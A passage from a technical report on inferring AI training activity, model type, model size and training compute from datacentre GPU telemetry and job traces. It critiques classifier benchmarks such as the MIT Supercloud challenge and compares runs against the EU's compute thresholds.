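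When several GPUs served one model in the LLM-PowerTrace recordings, their power also rose and fell together, so shared changes in power aren't unique to training. The timing of steps in a large training run can also drift, because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites evidence from a production cluster that such slowdowns can last for a whole job. A detector fitted to the steady timing of a short test might miss a run whose steps gradually became longer.

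Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 test runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. Vercellino and colleagues needed about three minutes just to load a 70-billion-parameter model and prepare the data for fine-tuning. Startup could therefore fill much of a short recording of a large model but would be a tiny part of a run that lasted weeks. The average results might not apply to startup alone or to the rest of the run alone.

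Rahman and Tajdari also chose the programs, and they acknowledge that their collection lacks services with many simultaneous users and the routine data processing that fills many data centres. The 3.06 percent false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the detector would mistake a busy commercial chatbot for training. The rate for such chatbots could be higher or lower, and measuring it would require recordings from real services.

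Production jobs often mix several kinds of work. Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator, pausing at intervals to produce test images, which is inference. On 16 servers, power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, with the largest changes during these tests. A 30-second window from a job labeled as training might therefore contain only inference, and a detector that correctly identified it could be marked wrong.

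Inference jobs can be just as uneven. One job on Acme tested a 7-billion-parameter model's programming ability. It spent 29.5 percent of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19 percent checking the generated programs while the GPU sat idle. About 40 percent of Acme's jobs failed, many soon after they started. The two detectors' datasets contain few jobs that switch between tasks like this or fail partway through, so the detectors' accuracy figures don't show how well they would classify such jobs.

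## Identifying the model family from a minute of GPU readings

Once a monitor has determined that a job trains a model, it may still need to identify the kind of model. The best-known public test of this is a challenge that MIT researchers set in 2022 with GPU readings from MIT Supercloud. The best published accuracy is above 95 percent, a figure that policy papers now cite. But the test readings were probably very similar to the training readings, so accuracy on new jobs could be lower.

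### The MIT challenge

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released readings from 3,430 labelled jobs and invited others to identify the model each job was training. All the jobs were training runs, so the challenge can't show whether a classifier would recognise the same models during inference. The labels should be reliable, because the researchers created this part of the dataset by running well-known models and recording which model each job used.

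The 26 classes cover ten model families. VGG, ResNet, Inception and U-Net process images, BERT and DistilBERT process language, and DimeNet, SchNet, PNA and NNConv are graph neural networks. Several families have more than one version, such as U-Net with nine and ResNet with six. A classifier that mistakes one version of ResNet for another is marked wrong, so its accuracy on the ten families would be at least as high as its accuracy on the 26 classes. Tang and colleagues report only the 26-class accuracy.

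MIT set a target of 95 percent accuracy. It hoped operators could use such classifiers to match jobs to suitable hardware and to notice faults or unauthorised use. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) had earlier given cryptocurrency mining and password cracking as examples of use an operator might want to detect.

For each GPU, the challenge provides about a minute of readings, taken roughly nine times a second. Each sample has 540 readings from each of seven sensors: GPU utilization, memory activity, free memory, memory in use, GPU temperature, memory temperature, and power. Tang and colleagues made separate datasets from the first minute of each job, the middle minute, and a minute chosen at random. They used 80 percent of the samples to train classifiers and the rest to test them.

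### Reducing a minute to 28 numbers

A sample contains 3,780 values (540 times seven), and most differ little from the ones just before and after. The most accurate method in the challenge paper reduces each sample to 28 values.

It first rescales every reading to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the whole dataset. For every pair of sensors, it then multiplies the two readings at each moment and adds up the products over the minute. It does the same for each sensor paired with itself. If M is the table of 540 rows and seven columns, the result is the seven-by-seven table MᵀM. The entry for power and temperature is the same as the entry for temperature and power, so only 28 entries are distinct, seven for single sensors and 21 for pairs.

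A toy example with two sensors and four readings shows what these numbers measure. The readings are already rescaled, so 1 means one standard deviation above average. Two sensors give three distinct entries.

| Job | Utilization (U) | Memory activity (M) | Sum of U × U | Sum of U × M | Sum of M × M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
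| C | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Jobs A and B have the same average and spread on both sensors. The only difference is that memory activity rises and falls with utilization in A but not in B, which changes the middle sum. Job C has the same pattern as A, but its utilization is higher throughout, which raises the first sum.

Tang and colleagues call their table a covariance matrix, but they don't first subtract each job's own average, as a true covariance would. Their table therefore keeps information about how high the readings are, as well as how they move together. If the averages were subtracted, jobs A and C would look identical.

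The method discards almost everything about timing. If we shuffled the four moments in the example, keeping each pair of readings together, all the sums would stay the same. So a classifier that uses these numbers can't use the rhythm of the training steps. It has to rely on each reading's typical level, how much it varies, and which readings rise together.

Even the 28 numbers are partly redundant, because free memory and memory in use add up to nearly the same total on every GPU. When one rises, the other falls by the same amount, so seven of the 28 entries are close to copies of others, apart from some changes of sign. Samsi and colleagues also found that jobs with high average utilization tended to have high power, memory activity and temperatures.

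Tang and colleagues trained a random forest on the 28 numbers. They also tried XGBoost, a method that adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost was 88.5 percent accurate on a random minute, and they used it to rank the 28 numbers by usefulness. The top three included the variation in GPU utilization and the variation in power. They describe the other one as the covariance of GPU and CPU utilization, but the samples contain no CPU readings, so they probably meant GPU utilization and memory activity.

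### Why the first minute is harder

The random forest correctly classified 93.0 percent of test samples from the middle minute, but only 81.8 percent from the first minute. The table compares it with the other main methods. Some of these first compressed the 3,780 values with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of values that vary most between samples. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap.

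| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 covariance entries | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, compressed readings | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Support vector machine, compressed readings | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| Support vector machine, 28 covariance entries | 67.2% | 73.2% | 70.6–71.7% |
| Best neural network for each minute | 82.7% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

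Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data, whatever the model. This fits most of the results, but the support vector machine with compressed readings did best on the first minute. This may be because the first minute begins at the same point in every job, so the hundredth reading comes from a similar stage each time. In a random minute, it could fall anywhere in a training step. A consistent starting point would help a method that uses the readings in order, but not one based on covariance.

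The neural networks read the samples in order, so they could have learned patterns over time that the covariance method discards, but they gained little from this. The best network was about a percentage point behind the random forest on the middle minute and about a point ahead on the same random-minute dataset. Its scores are also slightly inflated, because Tang and colleagues report each network's best score during training on the data they used to check it. Larger networks did much worse, with one reaching only 65.7 percent on the middle minute. Tang and colleagues think these networks may have fitted the training samples too closely.

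An operator could avoid the start-up problem by waiting a few minutes before sampling, but pauses later in the job would be harder to avoid. Li, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System*, took readings ten times a second from 2,149 jobs on the same cluster. In the median job, the GPUs were idle 16 percent of the time, at irregular intervals. A one-minute sample taken during a long pause contains little information about the model.

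### Using the whole job

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, tried to improve on the one-minute samples by using each job's full recording. Jobs vary in length, but an ordinary classifier needs the same number of inputs for each, so the team cut every recording into the same number of windows, either 100 or 1,000. They then calculated each sensor's average or standard deviation in each window. With 100 windows, each one covers 36 seconds of a one-hour job and six minutes of a ten-hour job.

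They also used a Fourier transform to describe each recording by its strongest repeating cycles. They compressed the results of each method and passed them to three standard classifiers. The windows worked best, the cycles did almost as well, and the best combinations reached 95 percent or more. For comparison, they ran the same classifiers on 100 or 1,000 consecutive readings from one part of each recording. The best of these results was 90 percent, using readings from the middle of the job.

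The random forest with covariance entries had already reached 93.0 percent, so this improves on the best earlier result by about two percentage points. Weiss and colleagues describe it as a five-point improvement on earlier work.

The method also needs the whole recording, so it can't identify a model until the job has ended. That might be acceptable for an operator studying last month's work or an investigator checking a developer's account of a finished run, but the method would be little use for noticing a months-long run in progress. Weiss and colleagues list classifying jobs earlier as future work.

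### Readings from the same job on both sides of the test

The 95 percent figure comes from 19,481 recordings of only 3,430 jobs, an average of almost six per job. Each GPU produces its own recording, so a job that used eight GPUs produced eight recordings, all with the same label.

Weiss and colleagues divided the recordings at random into a training set and a test set, using a standard tool that gives each class the same share of both sets. The tool doesn't keep recordings from the same job together, and they don't mention doing so another way. If they didn't, on average at least 82 percent of the test recordings would have had a counterpart from the same job in the training set. A recording is most likely to lack a counterpart when it is the only one from its job, which is true of at most 3,430 of the 19,481 recordings.

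Recordings from the same job are probably very similar, because GPUs that train one model together run the same code in step. Li, Arora and colleagues studied about 7,500 multi-GPU jobs on MIT Supercloud and found that the GPUs in a job had similar average utilization when all of them were active. In about 40 percent of the jobs, however, half or more of the GPUs were idle.

K-nearest neighbours, one of the three classifiers that Weiss and colleagues used, shows most clearly how near-copies raise the score. It gives a new recording the most common label among the seven or nine most similar training recordings. If a job used ten GPUs, a random split puts about eight of its recordings in the training set and two in the test set. The closest matches for those two are likely to be the other eight, so the classifier labels them correctly by matching them to recordings from the same job. It may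 have learned nothing that would help it classify another job training the same model.

A random forest can also benefit from near-copies, though less directly. Two of the seven sensors measure temperature, which depends partly on cooling and the server's location. A tree could learn one job's temperature range, a rule that would work on that job's other recordings but fail on other jobs.

If a classifier correctly identified every test recording with a counterpart in the training set, and those made up 82 percent of the total, it would need to get only about 72 percent of the rest right to reach 95 percent overall. Its real accuracy on new jobs could be well above 72 percent, because a classifier can also get answers right without near-copies to match, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

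The challenge's results probably have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues also treated each GPU's recording as a separate sample, and they note that samples from the same job have the same label. The 93.0 percent and the figures for the other methods may therefore also be too high.

Any idle GPUs in the labelled jobs are a useful check on what a classifier has learned. Their readings contain almost no information about the model that the job's other GPUs are training, so a classifier that still names the model correctly from those readings must be recognising the job or the server.

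### How a split by job would settle it

The remedy, as with PAI's repeated tasks, is to keep all of a job's recordings in either the training set or the test set and retrain the same classifiers. Weiss and colleagues chose their classifiers' settings by testing on parts of the training set, so each job's recordings should stay together in that step too. We could dismiss the concern about near-copies if accuracy stayed near 95 percent, but a sharp fall would mean that much of the reported accuracy came from recognising individual jobs.

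This test requires job numbers, which are missing from the files that Tang and colleagues prepared for the challenge. It can be run on the full dataset, where Samsi and colleagues attached an anonymised job number to every GPU recording. Anyone can download the data without an account from AWS's *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* page. The labelled recordings take up about 65 gigabytes, so a university group could easily repeat the work.

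No later study appears to have published the result of such a test. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop and short courses in which MIT students developed workload classification methods, among other projects, but it gives no new accuracy figures. Researchers still use the data for other purposes. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses the power readings to forecast the cluster's electricity demand, which doesn't require knowing what each job was.

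Splitting by job would remove the closest copies, but the test could still be too easy. The labelled jobs use standard public code and datasets, with about 130 jobs per class on average, so many may be nearly identical runs. A developer with its own code could train the same kind of model and produce quite different readings. To test for this, researchers would have to hold out a whole dataset, batch size or code version and see whether the classifier still recognised the model.

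*SIREN* (2025) warns that recognizing programs from their resource use can fail when a program appears in a form the classifier hasn't seen, or when other activity on the system disturbs the readings. It instead identifies programs using information about their files and the environment they run in, which cloud providers usually can't see.

### Which models the challenge covers

The 3,430 jobs are spread very unevenly between model families.

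| Type of model | Designs | Jobs | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models | U-Net | 1,431 | 42% |
| Image models | VGG, ResNet, Inception | about 1,500 | 44% |
| Language models | BERT, DistilBERT | roughly 400 | about a tenth |
| Graph neural networks | DimeNet, SchNet, PNA, NNConv | 131 | 4% |

U-Net's jobs are divided among nine versions with about 160 jobs each, so a classifier that always chose the most common of the 26 classes would be right for only about 7 percent of jobs. But overall accuracy depends little on the rarer classes. If the recordings follow roughly the same proportions as the jobs, a classifier could get every graph network wrong and still score about 96 percent. The published results don't give accuracy by class, so we don't know how well any method identified the rarer models.

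Splitting by job would make this shortage more obvious. PNA has 27 jobs, so a fifth of them would be five or six, and misclassifying one job would change the accuracy for that class by almost 20 points. Researchers would have to repeat the test with many different splits, or collect more jobs.

All ten model designs also date from 2020 or earlier, and none is a large language model that generates text. Today's largest language models mostly share one basic design, so a classifier would have to distinguish models that are far more alike than an image model and BERT. A regulator might only need to tell language models from image models. Researchers could use the challenge data to measure how well a classifier does this for these older designs, but neither paper reports it.

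The jobs are also tidier than most work on the cluster, since they are complete runs of well-known models. Li, Arora and colleagues estimated that development jobs and interactive programming sessions used about 27 percent of the GPU-hours on MIT Supercloud. The median job of either kind had an SM utilization of zero. A classifier trained only on the complete runs has no examples of these jobs in its training data.

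### Grouping programs by how they behave

Another approach is to sort programs by how they use the hardware, without trying to name them. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 programs, including language models, image generators, physics simulations and searches through large networks of links. The researchers wanted to predict what would happen if an operator limited a GPU's clock speed to save power, without testing each new program at every speed.

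They first grouped programs by power use. They read an AMD MI300X's power every one or two milliseconds and kept the readings above half the chip's rated limit. GPUs can briefly exceed this limit, so some readings were well above it. They sorted the readings into bands, each a tenth of the limit wide, and calculated the share in each band. Two programs count as similar if their shares are similar. Like the covariance entries, these shares don't depend on the order of the readings.

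The programs formed three groups: those whose power rarely exceeded the limit, those whose power often did, and a mixed group. A second grouping used the average activity of the compute units and memory, measured on NVIDIA A100s. It separated programs limited mainly by computation from those limited mainly by memory, with a third group in between.

None of these groups corresponds to a type of model. Stable Diffusion, which generates images, and some runs of a Llama language model were in the same high-power group as simulations of atoms and fluids. When Jain and colleagues added a Qwen language model that they hadn't used to form the groups, its closest match by power was a particle physics simulation with an almost identical power distribution.

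The same program can also change groups. Stable Diffusion moved from the mixed group to the high-power group when the batch size rose from 32 to 64. ResNet-50, one of the models in the MIT challenge, was in the high-power group when trained on one image dataset and in the mixed group when trained on another with the same batch size. Two programs for ranking web pages processed the same data, yet one was limited by computation and the other by memory.

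This doesn't matter for predicting power use. Jain and colleagues look up the most similar known program and assume that the new one will respond to a lower clock speed in the same way. A physics simulation can therefore be a good basis for predictions about a language model, or the reverse, if both load the chip in the same way. Jain and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one program at a time, keeping only one version of each so that a program couldn't be matched with a near-copy of itself. The average error was 4 percent for power and 3 percent for speed.

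Identifying a model instead requires readings that stay similar when the settings change but differ from those of every other kind of program. The *Minos* results don't rule this out, because the MIT classifiers use more sensors and might separate programs that look the same by power alone. But those classifiers were trained to choose among only 26 models, so they would label readings from the particle-physics simulation as one of the 26 unless their designers had added a "none of these" option.

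## Estimating model size and training compute

Knowing that a job trains a language model, for example, is not enough to tell how large the model is or how much computation its training took. These quantities need separate estimates because GPU memory limits the model's size, measured in parameters, throughout the run, while computation accumulates for as long as the run lasts.

Training a model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and so does a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Estimating training compute from model size requires the token count, which hardware readings don't show.

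### How memory limits the number of parameters

Developers usually train large models in mixed precision. The program does most arithmetic on 16-bit numbers for speed, but applies each update to a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters. The updates often use Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) adds up the memory this takes.

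| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| The parameter again, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same 16 bytes per parameter. Dividing a job's total GPU memory by 16 bytes gives the largest model it could train in this way. For example, a job with 64 V100s of 32 gigabytes each has 2,048 gigabytes, enough to train a model with 128 billion parameters. If the job only runs a finished model, it needs just 2 bytes per parameter, and the limit rises to about a trillion parameters. An analyst who can't tell training from inference would have to use the higher limit.

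The cap of 128 billion parameters applies only if the GPUs share a single copy of everything. In ordinary data parallelism, every GPU stores its own full copy, so the model can have at most 2 billion parameters however many GPUs the job has. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that such training ran out of memory above 1.4 billion. Their method, ZeRO, removes the duplicates in three stages. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) gives the largest model that 64 V100s can hold at each stage.

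| What the 64 GPUs divide between them | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 billion |
| The 32-bit copy and running averages | 4.2 | 7.6 billion |
| The gradients as well | 2.2 | 14.4 billion |
| The 16-bit parameters as well | 0.25 | 128 billion |

The scheduler's record is the same in all four cases, so the cap can be 64 times too high.

Acme allows a check of the memory cap against a model of known size. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bytes per parameter, those GPUs could hold at most 10.2 trillion parameters, 83 times the true size. Knowing how the laboratory split the model would lower this cap considerably. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that in an early version of the laboratory's software, each copy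 of the model occupied 32 GPUs. If each copy stored all 16 bytes per parameter on its own GPUs, the cap would be 160 billion parameters, 30 percent above the true size. If the 64 copies instead divided the 32-bit data among themselves, as in ZeRO's first stage, the cap would be about 610 billion.

### Memory that holds something else

Activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, can take up more memory than the 16 bytes per parameter. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, those bytes come to 24 gigabytes. Rajbhandari and colleagues put its activations at about 60 gigabytes, with batches of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed reduces them to about 8 gigabytes but adds about a third to the computation. Collecting all the gradients in one 32-bit block, which speeds up the exchange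 between GPUs, can take another 6 gigabytes. The same model might therefore need from 32 to 90 gigabytes.

Some free memory is also unusable because it is split into pieces that are too small. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw large training runs fail for lack of memory while over 30 percent of it was free.

Dividing a GPU's memory in use by 16 bytes per parameter gives only a slightly tighter cap on model size than dividing its total memory, because memory in use includes activations and memory that the software has reserved but not used. Half the GPUs on Acme's Kalos cluster had more than 60 of their 80 gigabytes in use. For those GPUs, using the memory in use instead of the total would lower the cap by less than a quarter.

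Recordings from inside the training program are much more informative. In the laboratory's memory snapshots, the parameters and optimizer state form a steady layer, with activations and gradients appearing and disappearing above it. The height of that layer would give a good estimate of model size. But the snapshots come from PyTorch, the software that ran the training, and leave out reserved memory. PyTorch usually keeps freed memory reserved for the next step, so a monitor outside the program would probably see one flat total.

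### Models larger than the cap

Activations, duplicates and reserved memory take up space, so they make the true model smaller than the cap, but offloading can make it larger. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version of Adam that keeps the 32-bit data in the server's main memory and updates the parameters on the CPU, so the GPU needs room only for 16-bit numbers. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) explains that a later system, ZeRO-Infinity, also uses fast disks.

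A Kalos server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to train a model with 40 billion parameters. Offloading data to the server's 2,048 gigabytes of main memory raises the cap to 168 billion, but moving data back and forth can take up to half the training time in some systems. Shanghai AI Laboratory avoided offloading for this reason, and less than half of Acme's main memory was in use. An analyst with readings of main memory could therefore judge whether offloading to it was likely, but offloading to disk would be harder to rule out.

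Smaller number formats raise the cap only modestly. NVIDIA (2022) introduced an 8-bit format with the H100 that takes half the space of a 16-bit one. Using it for the parameters and gradients saves 2 of the 16 bytes, which raises the cap by a seventh. Saving more would require shrinking the 32-bit copy or the running averages. Some update methods store the averages at lower precision, though Rajbhandari and colleagues warn that this can affect how well training works.

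With LoRA fine-tuning, the bound applies only to the parameters being trained, not to the size of the whole model. The frozen parameters need no gradients or running averages, so only the small added part takes 16 bytes per parameter. Two 80-gigabyte GPUs could fully train at most 10 billion parameters. With LoRA, they could in principle fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model, because its frozen parameters take 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, leaving 20 gigabytes for the added part and the activations.

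### Estimating size from network traffic

Another way to estimate a model's size is from the volume of gradients its GPUs exchange, which activations don't affect. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the volume for a common method of summing gradients across N GPUs, in which each GPU sends 2 × (N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients. A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, so in plain data parallelism on 64 GPUs, each GPU sends about 27.6 gigabytes per training step. Someone who measured that traffic could reverse the calculation to estimate the number of parameters.

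This estimate requires knowing how the program divides the work. Fully dividing the parameters with ZeRO increases traffic by 50%, so the same reading would then imply a model of about 4.7 billion parameters. Splitting each layer across GPUs adds another kind of traffic. The monitor would also have to measure traffic on the links inside each server often enough to separate one step from the next. None of the trace studies tested this method.

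### From GPU-hours to operations

The training computation of a job follows from four numbers:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × fraction of peak

The largest generative-AI job on ASI ran on more than 2,000 GPUs at once and used over 800,000 GPU-hours, which is about 17 days if it held 2,000 GPUs throughout. Li and colleagues call the GPUs "high-end" but don't say which GPU model they were. The table shows how much computation the job would have done on two of the GPU types in the cluster.

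| Assumed GPU | Peak, trillion 16-bit operations per second | Total at 40% of peak | Total at full peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| H800 | 989 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The estimate thus varies by a factor of about three depending on which GPU the job used. The H800 figure may be too high. ASI's inventory groups H800s with three other less common GPU types, which together make up about 2.8 percent of the fleet, or some 4,350 GPUs, and the job would have needed nearly half of them. The cluster also has about 26,000 H20s, a chip that NVIDIA slowed down to meet US export rules. If the job ran on those, even the A100 figure is too high.

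NVIDIA's H100 page lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the figure in the table, because it includes the speedup from sparsity, a feature that skips some of the numbers in a fixed pattern. Training doesn't normally use sparsity, so using the larger figures would double every estimate. NVIDIA's 2022 description of the chip gives both values, with preliminary figures of 1,000 trillion and 2,000 trillion, and its A100 data sheet likewise lists 312 trillion and 624 trillion. The specifications in *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) confirm the lower values, with 989.4 trillion for the H100 and 311.9 trillion for the A100.

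The H800 row also relies on the assumption that the chip is as fast as the H100 it derives from. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) measured up to 1,472 trillion operations per second with sparsity on an H800, about a quarter below the H100's rating. The researchers may have tested a slower version of the chip. At the measured speed, the job's total at 40 percent would be about 8.5 × 10^23.

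The estimate also depends on the number format, because the H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The 8-bit peak gives a safe upper bound, which is 5.7 × 10^24 operations for this job on H800s. Newer chips widen the range further. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, seven times the A100's rate.

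### Why utilization can't stand in for the fraction of peak

These estimates assume that GPUs run at 40 percent of their peak speed, but real training can be far slower. Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a 40-billion-parameter model with existing software on two servers of V100s and measured about 5 trillion operations per second on each GPU. With their own software, they trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 V100s at over 38 trillion operations per second on each. NVIDIA (2019) rates the fastest common V100 at 125 trillion, so the first run reached about 4 percent of peak and the second about 30 percent, a difference that cannot be inferred from GPU-hours alone.

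Many traces include a utilization reading, which can overstate the fraction of peak performance that the formula needs. On Acme, median GPU utilization was 97 percent on one cluster and 99 percent on the other, but median SM activity was about 40 percent. For a job with 40 percent SM activity, putting 99 percent into the formula would overstate the computation by at least a factor of two. Even SM activity is too high, since it counts waiting time. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that GPU utilization can stay high while the fraction of peak falls, if data movement limits the program's speed.

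Developers calculate the fraction of peak speed a job reaches by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires, then dividing by the combined peak speed of all the GPUs. An outsider has neither the token rate nor the model's design. The best substitute is the method in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, which multiplies tensor activity (the share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy) by the clock speed as a fraction of its rated speed. If the matrix units are busy in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80 percent of its rated speed, the GPU is running at about 40 percent of its peak speed.

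Hardware counters include the operations used to recompute activations, while the developer's calculation leaves them out. With full recomputation, the counter's total could be about a third higher for the same run.

Among the company traces, only Acme is known to have tensor readings, and users can't match them to most jobs. Without usable readings, an analyst has to assume a fraction of the GPU's peak speed or use the full peak. The full peak is a safe upper bound because even a benchmark that only multiplies matrices falls short of it. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2018), the best 16-bit result on a V100 was 87 trillion operations per second, 70 percent of the rated peak.

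### The most each trace could contain

None of the six traces contains a known training run above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In most of them, the GPUs could not have done that much arithmetic in the period covered.

| Trace | What the calculation assumes | Most computation |
|---|---|---|
| Philly | All 2,490 GPUs at V100 peak for five months | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Helios | The largest of the four clusters, 2,112 GPUs, at V100 peak for six months | 4.2 × 10^24 |
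| PAI | All 6,742 GPUs at V100 peak for two months | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| MIT Supercloud | All 448 V100s at peak for a year | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Acme | All 4,704 A100s at 40% of peak for six months | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| ASI | Only the largest generative-AI job, on H800s at 16-bit peak | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The Philly and PAI figures are overestimates. Philly's GPUs had 12 or 24 gigabytes of memory, while V100s have 16 or 32, so Philly must have used other chips, almost certainly slower ones. Weng and colleagues list 1,912 V100s on PAI, 28 percent of its GPUs, and the rest were slower. PAI's largest job requested a little over 1,000 GPUs, so no job came close to using the whole cluster.

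Running at V100 peak, all 6,416 GPUs in Helios could have performed about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in six months, which is above the threshold. But Hu and colleagues describe four independent clusters and a ban on training across separate high-speed networks, so a run would normally have stayed in one cluster. The largest job used 2,048 GPUs, and the longest lasted 50 days. A single job with that size and duration would have performed 1.1 × 10^24 operations at V100 peak.

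On Acme, the conclusion depends on how efficiently the GPUs worked, because at full peak they could have performed 2.3 × 10^25 operations. Kalos, the larger of the two clusters, could have performed 1.2 × 10^25. Published readings put its median streaming multiprocessor (SM) activity at about 40 percent, so the average couldn't have exceeded 70 percent even if every reading above the median had been 100 percent. The matrix units work only when an SM is active, so Kalos could have performed at most about 8.4 × 10^24 operations. To reach 10^25, a run that used both clusters would have had to occupy every GPU for six months at 43 percent of peak. No single run could have done this, because the laboratory trained several models in that time.

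The evidence is weaker for ASI. The cluster's total capacity is too large to rule anything out. If all 155,410 GPUs were A100s at 40 percent of peak, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in six months. The figure in the table is low only because of the size of the largest job, and a developer could have trained one model in several jobs. Nine jobs as large as the largest, all on H800s at 40 percent of peak, would together pass 10^25. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone did this, but Alibaba left the largest pre-training runs out of the trace.

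The traces are more useful for lower compute thresholds. The EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak throughput, the 2,048 A100s that trained Acme's 123-billion-parameter model would pass that figure in four and a half days. ASI's largest job also exceeds it if it ran on either of the GPUs in the earlier table.

### Joining the jobs that make up one run

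The formula estimates the compute used by one recorded job, but a long training run is seldom a single job. On Acme, pretraining jobs that stopped because of memory errors in a GPU had used an average of about 16,000 GPU-hours. At 40 percent of peak throughput, that is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,400 jobs of that size, and a monitor that compared each job separately with the threshold would miss it.

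An analyst also has to decide which jobs to include. Jeon and colleagues report that jobs killed by users took 37.7 percent of Philly's GPU time and failed jobs took 17.8 percent, so counting only successful jobs would leave out about 55 percent of it. Hu and colleagues attribute over a third of Philly's GPU time to failed jobs, so the two studies may have sorted killed and failed jobs differently.

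Some of the jobs that users killed partway through probably produced usable models. Jeon and colleagues looked at how the error fell during training in about 2,500 jobs. Around three-quarters of the successful jobs came within 0.1 percent of their best result in the first 40 percent of their passes through the data, and killed jobs showed a similar pattern.

Including every job creates the opposite error because some jobs repeat work. After a failure, a run restarts from its last saved state and repeats the lost steps. An early 104-billion-parameter run on Acme lost a lot of progress this way. A month later, the laboratory saved its 123-billion-parameter model more often and lost much less. GPU-hours include the repeated steps, but a calculation from the model's size and token count doesn't.

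The program's log makes it fairly easy to link jobs from the same training run. Shanghai AI Laboratory's logs recorded the step at which each job began and ended. If one job stops at step 41,000 and the next starts at step 40,000, they very probably belong to the same run, and 1,000 steps were repeated. But outside analysts rarely have these logs.

An analyst with only the scheduler's record could identify restarts by looking for jobs from the same user that request the same number of GPUs and start soon after one another. This would find many restarts on Acme, where the median gap after a fault in the links between GPUs was 0.2 minutes. But the average gap was 96 minutes, and after a network error it was almost ten hours, partly because engineers had to restart jobs by hand, sometimes at night. The rule would also miss a run that resumed with a different number of GPUs or on another cluster,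 and it could treat two unrelated models that one team trained in succession as a single run.

A compute ceiling calculated from all of a customer's GPU-hours avoids the matching problem. But if the customer also serves models or trains several at once, the ceiling may be many times larger than the compute used in any single training run.

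## Checking a classifier before it is used on a real cluster

An operator or regulator who adopts a classifier will usually apply it to jobs unlike those it was trained on. Beforehand, they can check whether it still works on another cluster or in a later year. They can also check how many false alarms it will raise, which depends heavily on how rare its target is.

### The same fields on three clusters

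Job records from different clusters contain many of the same fields, but the values in those fields can differ greatly.

| | PAI, 2020 | Acme, 2023 | ASI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median run time | 23 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 hours |
| GPUs requested, median | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPUs requested, mean | 2.6 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Work that names a required GPU model | 6% | Not applicable, since every GPU is an A100 | Over 99% |
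| Tasks that request only part of a GPU | 81% | Not reported | 15% |

Most of these figures come from Li and colleagues, who compared ASI with the two older traces. The units don't always match, because Weng and colleagues measured PAI's 23-minute figure by instance and its 6 percent figure by task, while the ASI figures are by job.

The choice of unit can change the result considerably. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* puts the median job on other clusters, including PAI, at 1.7 to 7.2 times Acme's two minutes, or roughly 3 to 14 minutes. That conflicts with the 23-minute median reported for PAI, probably because one paper counted GPU jobs and the other counted instances. *Characterization* also gives PAI's mean request as 0.7 GPUs, not 2.6. Anyone comparing clusters should therefore recalculate each field from the original files, using one definition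 throughout.

### Change over time or a different purpose

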